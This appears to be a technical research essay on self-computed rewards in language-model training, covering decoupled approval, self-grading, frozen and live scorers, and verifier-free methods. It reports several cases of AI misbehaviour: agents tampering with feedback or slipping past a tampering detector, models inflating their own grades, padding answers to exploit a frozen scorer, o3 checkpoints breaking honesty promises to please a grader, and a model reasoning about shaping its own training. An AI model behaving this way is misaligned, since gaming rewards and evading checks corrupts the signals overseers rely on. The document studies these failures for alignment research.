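*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method meant to avoid reinforcing tampering by an agent that may be able to corrupt its feedback. A supervisor rates actions by their overall desirability, including their consequences, so the agent only needs to maximize its immediate rating. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the update uses only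 that rating.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper with its feedback. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent then receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupling, the agent gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so the extra 10 is added half the time whichever action is rated. The average rating is then 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so training reinforces working.

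The general proof uses an identity that also governs the log-probability reward. Write δ(k) for the true rating of query k and c for the corruption. The expected update is

E[ (δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) ∇ log π(k) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ].

The expectation of the product splits into two factors only because c does not depend on k. One factor, E[∇ log π(k)], is zero, so the corruption has no effect on average.

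Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. These are the results for the policy-gradient versions, together with ordinary agents for comparison:

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78 | 1.0 |
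| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent cannot alter | 6 | 14.8 |

An agent trained on rewards it cannot alter gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came before decoupling. An agent that maximizes only its immediate rating tampered when it came across a block but did not go looking for one. In the Q-learning versions, decoupling lowered tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The detector backfired because the agent learned to move each block in small steps that the detector missed.

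The supervisor in these runs was unrealistically good, since the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. The experiment tests whether the incentive disappears with ratings this good, but not whether people could provide them.

The guarantee no longer applies if the model rates itself. Uesato and colleagues already consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise their own feedback. An answer that includes its own grade is an obvious example. The query contains both the answer and the grade, so any query about that answer includes the inflated grade.

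Having the model grade under a separate prompt closes that route, but the measure can still drift. It now changes through the update on the query, even if the agent carried out some other action. An equal change for all answers would cancel out, but in the earlier two-answer example, training raised the log-probability reward for the first answer, which it had just reinforced, and lowered it for the second. The proof also treats each state separately, whereas updating a network on one prompt changes its answers and grades on others.

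### The self-grading lemma

Africa and Ting apply tampering theory to a language model that writes its own grade. They consider an agent whose reward, between 0 and 1, depends on an observation instead of the true state. A task action affects the observation only by changing the state. Wireheading, in their usage, means choosing an action that manipulates the observation directly. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

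- One manipulating action gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- Every task action gives an expected reward of at most r_task, which is below 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

The manipulating action is strictly better than any task action in every state. With discount factor γ, manipulating at every step yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can obtain. Taking one task action and then acting optimally yields at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), where r_task is the reward for the task action. Manipulating therefore yields at least 1 − r_task more. If r_task is at most 0.8, the difference is at least 0.2, whatever the value of γ.

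The proof is short because the lemma's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. Self-grading satisfies those assumptions almost by construction. In self-grading, an action is an answer plus a grade, and the reward is the grade. The model can always write the top grade, while an honest grade averages less than 1 unless the work is perfect. In a forum post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting therefore call wireheading "the correct solution" to the problem that the training poses.

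Once the grades reach the maximum, a good summary and a page of nonsense earn the same reward, so the lemma does not imply that the answers will get worse.

### What happened when the grade was the reward

The experiment compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

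Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the two conditions with grading, the model wrote an answer and then a grade for it, and REINFORCE adjusted the likelihood of the tokens in both.

The model's average grade for its own summaries exceeded their measured quality by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Since the prompts were the same, the extra 0.37 comes from letting the grade set the reward. The other 0.55, more than half the inflation, was ordinary overconfidence that appeared even when the grade didn't affect the reward. The Honest condition rewarded good summaries rather than accurate grades, so it did nothing to correct this overconfidence.

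Part of the 0.37 difference comes from a fall in quality. Quality in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.05, which puts the average grade near 0.97. If the Honest model's summaries were about as good as the control's, at 0.20, its average grade was about 0.75. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference and worse summaries for 0.15.

ROUGE, the overlap score used for quality, is low for a good summary that uses different words from the reference, so an honest grader could give a much higher score. This largely doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because both used the same score, but it does affect comparisons between tasks. Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20, and Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading is worse on ambiguous tasks. But inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the measured quality. A model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly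 and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, so the smaller figure may reflect an easier task rather than more honest grading.

Mistral-7B inflated its own grades on arithmetic but still answered 75 per cent of the problems correctly. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. That explanation is doubtful here because the grade was the whole reward, so correct work could add nothing once the model gave itself full marks. The model may have kept an ability it already had, or improved early on, while its grades still varied partly with the quality of its answers.

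The result is limited as evidence about current practice, mainly because the model could increase its reward just by learning to write one number. In the self-rewarding loops that used DPO on answers, the training text did not include the grades, and with confidence rewards there is no grade to write. The models were also small, and a larger one might not inflate its grades, or might inflate them less visibly. Africa and Ting do not consider the problem large at present, because developers usually filter self-evaluated data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models learn online without supervision.

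### Tampering without a plan

Tampering theory describes agents that compare the consequences of their actions, but the self-grading experiment did not require the model to do this, so the theory may not apply to such training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policy-gradient training does not generally produce agents that want reward. Instead, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at dealing with rubbish, but if it has never pressed its own reward button, training has never strengthened button-pressing. Theorems guaranteeing that training finds the highest-reward policy assume that the agent tries everything, which real agents don't do.

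The same argument predicts that a model that grades itself will inflate its grades. An overconfident model gives itself high grades from the start, so it presses the equivalent of the button in the first few rounds. Suppose it writes a grade of 1.0 in 30 per cent of cases and 0.6 in the rest, whatever the quality of the answer. The average reward is 0.72, so a grade of 1.0 has an advantage of +0.28 and a grade of 0.6 has −0.12. Each update therefore makes grades of 1.0 more common, even if the model has no concept of reward. Once every grade is 1.0, every advantage is zero, so the grades no longer provide a signal for improving the answers.

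The lemma therefore gives the right prediction for self-grading, although the mechanism is reinforcement rather than choice. Uesato and colleagues offer a better general method, which is to ask in which direction the algorithm's expected update pushes the policy, without assuming anything about what the agent wants. By that test, training will find a way of tampering, even if the model never plans to, when the model sometimes tampers by chance and the output that tampers also receives the extra reward. Inflating a written grade meets both conditions. Causing a lasting shift in the parameters that grade later batches does not meet the second, because the reward arrives too late for the algorithm to credit the answer that caused it.

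A model that understood its training could get around this limit by choosing answers for their effect on later updates. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* makes a related objection to Turner's thesis, arguing that meta-learning undermines it even for policy gradients. A network trained on enough tasks may develop its own learning process, which could pursue reward in ways the outer algorithm does not.

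There is evidence that reinforcement learning can make models act on what they believe their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

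Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader, which the self-graders above need not have done. The o3 checkpoints tried to satisfy an external grader without altering it, which is not yet tampering. Planned tampering would also require a model to think about how its behaviour in training changes it. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stop-gradient would not prevent a model that reasoned this way from influencing its own measure, because the model could work out the effect that the update leaves out.

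## Freezing the measure or tying it to outside evidence

One way to keep a measure from drifting is to have a saved copy of the model do all the scoring, since training cannot alter that copy. Zhao and colleagues tested this with self-certainty by comparing a run scored by a fixed copy of the base model with a run scored by the model in training. Around update 100, the policy scored by the fixed copy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the model in training stayed stable to the end.

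The trick works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If 300 tokens of solution average 15 and 300 tokens of predictable padding average 25, the whole answer scores 20. With a frozen copy, the padding adds these 5 points throughout training. With a live measure, training also makes the model more certain of its ordinary solutions. Once those average 22, the same padding adds only 1.5. This may explain part of the difference between the runs, though GRPO's rescaling can magnify even a small bonus.

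In Zhao and colleagues' own Qwen2.5-7B run, live self-certainty encouraged the model to go on to unrelated problems, which contradicts their conclusion that a live measure prevents this kind of exploitation. The comparison was also short. The frozen copy failed after about 3,200 problems (each update used 224 answers, seven per problem), and some live measures have lasted longer than that before collapsing.

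These results fit together if frozen and live measures fail in different ways. A frozen measure has fixed errors, so enough optimization will lead the policy to the answer the measure overrates most, if the policy ever writes something similar. The errors of a live measure change as the policy changes. If training reinforces good answers early, their scores rise, and the policy may never find the overrated one. But if the policy drifts into a mistake, the measure can come to give that mistake high scores too, and then nothing in the training loop discourages it.

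A frozen measure is easier to debug because its errors don't change while a developer looks for them. A developer who finds the padding trick can rescore old answers, add a length rule and start again. The drawback is that a frozen measure can't improve during training.

### Delayed and mixed copies

Zhao and colleagues suggest compromising in larger experiments by either refreshing the frozen copy from time to time or combining its scores with the live model's. The log-probability reward with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows what each option can achieve.

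If the developer refreshes the copy after every full round of training, the process is the repeated retraining already analysed, and it leads to the same result as training on the live measure. Refreshing less often only delays that result, which gives the developer more time to notice a problem.

Mixing does change it. Let a share λ of the reward come from the latest policy and the rest from the starting model, which is also the reference for the penalty, with coefficient k. One round then gives

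π_new ∝ π_ref^(1 + (1−λ)/k) · π_old^(λ/k).

If the live share λ is below the coefficient k, a policy that starts from the reference converges to the reference raised to the power 1 + 1/(k − λ). The threshold for collapse falls from k = 1 to k = λ. With a reference of (0.6, 0.4) and k = 0.5, a fully live measure causes collapse. The preferred answer's probability ends at 0.77 with a frozen measure, 0.88 with a quarter of the scoring live, and 1 with half of it live. At the coefficient of 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues used, the live share would have to stay below half a per cent to avoid collapse. The frozen share also keeps its fixed errors.

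Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also combine copies from different times, but for another purpose. Their copies supply answers, while the current model does all the judging. The problem they address is that the best and worst answers from an improving model become harder to tell apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between preferred and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds of self-rewarding. The DPO update is proportional to

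∇ log π(preferred answer) − ∇ log π(rejected answer),

which approaches zero as the two answers become alike, so training stalls.

Each round of their method has three stages:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-graded answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
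2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model grades one of them above the preferred answer, it takes that answer's place.
3. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is discarded.

After two such rounds, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which take about the same compute, gave 19.7 per cent. The length-controlled rates were 27.9 and 19.9 per cent. Most of the gain came from the old answers, since four rounds without the future model reached 25.7 per cent. The advantage was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which reached 38.7 per cent against 35.6. On grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.3 per cent, compared with 55.0 after ordinary self-rewarding and 53.0 before either kind of training.

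Only the initial model's answers stay fixed here. The judge changes every round, so if it starts rating a mistake highly, that mistake becomes the preferred answer. The method strengthens the signal but doesn't make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate evaluation model. Its 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging and its 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, with both ways of choosing pairs.

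### Two models that vote together

Another response is to use a second model to dilute the first one's mistakes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first measure those mistakes. They compare each reward r with r*, the reward the correct answer would have given, and with r̃, the reward the policy's own samples would have given. Their noise rate is the average of |r − r*|. Their coupling rate is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, so it is 1 when a model learns from a vote among its own answers. They also use a third measure to compare the rewards wrongly withheld with those wrongly given.

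Suppose 60 per cent of the answers to a problem agree on a wrong result, 30 per cent are right and 10 per cent are wrong in some other way. Majority vote rewards the 60 per cent and not the 30 per cent, so its noise rate is 0.9. A softer rule, which gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the vote, has a noise rate of 0.58. If the majority answer had been right, the noise rate would have been zero for majority vote and 0.34 for the softer rule. Which rule is better therefore depends on how far the majority can be trusted.

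Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, deliberately corrupting correct rewards to find out which errors do the most harm. At the same noise rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones. A false reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer instead of just weakening the push towards the right one.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two copies of the model on different problems. Each copy writes eight answers to a problem, and the program pools the votes. The reward is

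r = α · (majority reward) + (1 − α) · (share of the pooled vote),

where α is the pair's combined confidence in the most common answer. When α is low, the program also drops some of the majority answers from the update. After training, the developer merges the copies into one model.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and tested it on six competition benchmarks. The figures are percentages.

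| Reward in training | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model's written judgement | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER performs nearly as well as training on correct answers. But the right-hand column shows that every self-computed reward left the model less likely to solve a problem in eight attempts than it was before training, with RLER causing the smallest drop. Sharpening would cause such a drop, since it removes rare right answers along with rare wrong ones.

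RLER keeps nothing fixed and uses no outside information. Pooling removes mistakes that only one copy makes. When the pooled majority was wrong, dropping answers reduced the noise rate from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent, so about half of the reward was still misplaced. Two copies of one model will share many mistakes from the start, and a vote between them cannot reveal these shared mistakes.

### The probability of a known answer

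No copy of the model can alter a reference answer y*. In VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the reward is π(y* | x, z), the probability the model assigns to y* given the question x and its own reasoning z.

Suppose only one string counts as correct, and after some reasoning the model would write it 30 per cent of the time. A verifier that checks sampled answers gives a reward of 1 in three cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, so both methods have the same objective. The variance of VeriFree's gradient estimate is never larger than the verifier's, because VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the answer.

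The equality also settles what the measure term is doing. The VeriFree gradient is the average of

π_θ(y* | x, z) [ ∇ log π_θ(z | x) + ∇ log π_θ(y* | x, z) ],

where the right-hand part is the measure term. Training with a verifier contains the same thing under another name. Whenever the model happens to write y*, the update makes y* more likely after that reasoning. This happens with probability π_θ(y* | x, z), so on average it contributes exactly the VeriFree measure term. Moving the measure here amounts to ordinary learning of the right answer, and the reward reaches 1 only when the model is certain to write it.

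A correct answer can still earn little reward if its form differs from the reference, as when a model writes 1.6 and the reference is 8/5. Adding other correct forms of each answer to the training data improved results slightly. A model that sees the same problems many times could also memorize their answers and earn full reward regardless of its reasoning. Only a test on new problems would reveal this.

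In the main experiment, three Qwen3 base models trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, identical models learned from a separate 1.5-billion-parameter network that judged whether an answer matched the reference. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas:

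| Model size | Before training | Verifier network | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

The two methods perform about equally well, as the mathematics predicts. This is a good result for VeriFree, which needs no second network. In the largest model, the average probability of the reference answer correlated with test accuracy during training, at 0.82. A model's confidence in a known answer seems to be a far better guide to its accuracy than its confidence in its own output.

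Longer reference answers need a different formula, because a small change in one token's probability can greatly change the product. With token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. If the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, although that token is still very unlikely under the model. *RLPR* therefore averages the probabilities, which gives 0.54 before the rise and 0.55 after it. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, training with the average led to a score of 55.4 per cent on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. Training with the product led to 33.5 per cent, below the untrained model's 41.4.

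Averaging token probabilities has a weakness too, since a single decisive token has little effect on the reward. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token reference are routine, with a probability of 0.95 each, and the remaining one decides whether the answer is right. The reward is 0.95 if the reasoning also gives that token a probability of 0.95, and falls only to 0.86 if the reasoning gives it 0.05. Other small differences between answers can easily hide a gap of that size.

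*RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Reasoning that raises the reference's score from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.2, and reasoning that lowers the score gets zero. Under GRPO the subtraction alone would cancel out, so any benefit must come from the cut-off at zero or from the rewards' effect on prompt filtering. Leaving out the subtraction and cut-off lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

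Unlike VeriFree, *RLPR* treats the reward as a constant and leaves out the measure term. The update includes the answer the model wrote, but the reward does not depend on that answer because the program replaces it with the reference answer before scoring. The written answer's contribution to the update therefore averages to zero, and only the reasoning receives a useful signal. This avoids teaching the model to write the right answer after bad reasoning, but it also removes the part of the gradient that teaches the answer itself.

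The results do not suggest that much was lost. After training on 77,000 non-mathematical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 per cent over seven benchmarks, up from 40.9. Training with a rule-based verifier gave 52.6, and a reproduction of VeriFree gave 49.4. The lead over the rule-based verifier was wider for Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3 against 38.5.

Rules do badly outside mathematics because they reject right answers in unexpected wording. In a comparison with human labels on 50 general prompts, the rules ranked a right answer above a wrong one 61 per cent of the time and a trained verifier did so 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The probability reward did much better than both, even when a model of only half a billion parameters computed it. The answers came from a model that had not trained on this reward, so the test cannot show how well the reward ranks answers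 once a policy starts to exploit it.

### Using labels to train the judge

Many prompts have no reference answer, but people may have ranked answers to similar ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, use such rankings to keep a live judge accurate. Every training batch mixes three kinds of data, and one model learns from all of them with GRPO. On problems with known answers, a program checks the result. On prompts with ranked answers, the model scores the answers and earns Kendall's τ, which is

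(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs).

If three answers are ranked with one pair in the wrong order, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. On open-ended prompts, the model writes several answers and scores them together, and these scores become the rewards.

The rankings and the known answers stay fixed, while the scores on open-ended prompts can change. The model gains nothing by giving all its answers high scores, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and τ depends only on order. The weakness is that the ranked answers were collected in advance, so they may not cover the kinds of answers the policy writes as it changes. The scores on open-ended prompts could then increasingly favor some new stylistic habit without lowering τ.

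With Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on reasoning tests, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for a pipeline with a separate, frozen reward model. As a judge, it scored 85.2 on RewardBench, and the separate reward model scored 83.6. This is better evidence for using a judge that keeps training than the self-rewarding loops provided, because URPO's judge kept learning from outside labels and slightly outscored a model trained only to judge. However, RewardBench consists of answers from other models, so it does not test how well URPO judges its own answers.

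Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, avoid that gap by labelling the policy's current answers. Their setting is mathematics with a verifier. When the model finishes a solution, the program reads the probability that it would next write a certain token s, which otherwise never occurs in text. The self-score is

r_s = β_v [ log π_θ(s | x, y) − c ],

where c is the average log-probability of s under the original model and β_v is a scaling constant. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training minimizes (r_s − r_v)², with r_v the verifier's reward of 0 or 1.

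The formula rearranges the standard solution for a reward with a KL penalty, as DPO does, and drops a normalizing constant that is close to zero here because s starts out so improbable. For instance, if c is −23 and β_v is 0.1, a self-score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, or about two in a million. The probability of s can therefore encode the verdict even though the model almost never writes s. Reading the verdict takes at most one extra token.

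Once the self-score fits the verifier's scores well, it becomes part of the training reward. The advantage is then (1 − w) times the verifier's advantage plus w times the advantage from self-scores, and w is zero for any group whose self-scores hardly differ. The verifier also scores the answers that exploit the self-score. If the policy gives a wrong answer a self-score of 0.9, the verifier gives it 0, and minimizing the squared error between the two scores lowers the self-score.

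The verifier stays fixed while everything else can move towards it, including towards its mistakes. Yang, Liu and colleagues hope the self-score will partly offset the verdict when a rule rejects a correct answer because of its format. It may do so for scattered errors, but a self-score trained on a consistent error will learn that error. On prompts without a verifier, nothing corrects the self-score, so it becomes an ordinary live measure with a better starting point.

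### Filtering tasks or grounding rewards in self-play

All of these methods take their prompts from outside. In self-play, the model also invents its own problems, which adds another source of error. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested where outside evidence helps most in self-play. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and as solver, it predicts the program's output 16 times. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

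Outside evidence can enter through the filter on programs or through the rewards. The filter can run each program twice and admit it only if it works and prints the same output both times. The solver's reward can depend on whether its answer matches the true output, or on agreement, the share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer. The proposer's reward can measure failure against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiments in a tiny made-up language for integer arithmetic, where a program's output is never ambiguous. Before training, accuracy was about 14 per cent on Python and 53 per cent on the made-up language.

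| Filter | Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python (%) | Made-up language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

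The solver learned nearly as well from agreement as from true outputs when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed when it was off. The runs rewarded for agreement collapsed within about 200 steps, when all 16 attempts matched and almost none were right. The runs rewarded for true outputs collapsed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output varies between executions, for example with the order in which Python prints a set, and the solver learns nothing from matching one particular output of such a program.

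Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than the reward. The Python results in the table support this. In the made-up language, however, a truthful reward prevented collapse without any filter, though the model barely improved. The filter is also a form of outside evidence, because it needs a machine to run the programs. It ensures that each problem has a definite answer but doesn't give the solver that answer, so all 16 attempts could still agree on a wrong output for a valid program.

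This may not have happened partly because the runs were short. At eight problems per step, 700 steps cover 5,600 problems, and majority vote on ordinary mathematics has also remained stable for that long. Late in training, the filtered runs accepted fewer than 1 per cent of new proposals, so the solver mostly repeated old problems. This may also have helped, because majority vote has proved unusually safe on small fixed sets of problems.

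Without the filter, agreement runs collapsed sooner when the true output set the proposer's reward than when the proposer's own claim did, and it is unclear why. Pu and colleagues suggest that a truthful standard leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus fastest, but elsewhere they say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. Both could be true at different stages of training, but the experiment does not separate them, and the two runs reached the same end state.

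They also let through a fraction of the rejected programs, and agreement diverged from true accuracy at a much smaller leak than the one that made test accuracy collapse. A leak of 5 per cent raised the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems of the same kind hardly changed (67.4 to 66.8 per cent). Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent at a leak of 20 per cent, but 0.4 per cent at a leak of 40 per cent.

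### Tasks with no verifier

Researchers could count a model's false verdicts on Countdown because a rule could check each answer. No such rule exists for open-ended work such as essays, advice and research plans, but a developer can periodically pay people to label a sample of answers, then compare those labels with the model's grades.

The number of labels needed depends on how small a change the developer needs to detect. If 70 per cent of answers are good, 200 random labels estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points, and a change between two such samples has to exceed about 9 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. With 1,000 labels, the margins are about 3 and 4 points. A decline of two points a month would go unnoticed for some time with either sample size.

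The model's own grades can make the estimate from the labels more precise. Gao and colleagues adapt prediction-powered inference, which combines a few labelled observations with predictions on many unlabelled ones, to models that shape their own future data. In its simplest form, the method averages the model's grades over a large sample and subtracts their average error on the labelled part. Suppose the model gives 10,000 answers an average grade of 0.80. People also label 200 of those answers, and on these the labels average 0.70 and the model's grades average 0.79. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71. If grades and labels usually agree closely, so that their differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error falls from about 6 points with the labels alone to about 3.5.

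The correction is valid only for the model that produced those answers and grades, so each round of training needs new labels. It also helps least when the judge has come to give every answer full marks, which is when the developer needs it most. Such a judge adds no information, so the margin of error goes back to what the labels alone would give. Cross-scoring would easily show that the judge has changed, but people have to check whether the answers got worse.

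Which answers people label matters as much as how many they label. In the self-play runs with a 40 per cent leak, average accuracy over a mixed set of tests was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3, although the model could no longer do the task it was training on. A developer who spread the labels evenly over everything the model does could miss this kind of failure. The labelled answers should come mostly from the kind of task the model is training on, and they should be chosen at random. If the model's own grades determine which answers people see, people may never see the ones it wrongly rates highly. Decoupled approval uses a similar precaution, in that the agent's action doesn't influence which action the supervisor rates.

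Damage from a faulty signal can also take a long time to appear. Pu and colleagues trained one model with a strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5 per cent of rejected programs through. Its accuracy matched that of a run with no leak until step 400, 250 steps after the leak began, but at step 450 it was 42.0 per cent, against 67.4 per cent for the run with no leak. Run-to-run variation may account for part of this gap, because a model with the same leak from the beginning ended near 67 per cent. Labelling answers for quality reveals damage only after it has happened. Comparing labels with the model's own grades on its training prompts should give an earlier warning, because the two diverged even when the leak was too small to affect test accuracy.

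Labelled samples miss most rare failures. If 200 labelled answers contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would mean thousands of cases for a widely used model. Labels also become less reliable as a check when they are reused. A developer who repeatedly keeps the checkpoint that labellers like best is selecting for whatever pleases them, so the labels gradually become another reward.

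Collecting more labels does not reveal an error that the labellers share. If people prefer confident, well-organized essays, a model that becomes more confident and less accurate will get high grades from them and from itself, so the two sets of grades will agree. This is most likely on work that people struggle to judge, which is also where developers most want a self-computed reward. Some of this work can eventually be checked against outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or an experiment worked. These outcomes do not depend on anyone's taste, but they may arrive months later and reflect an earlier version of the model, which has since gone through many more rounds of training.
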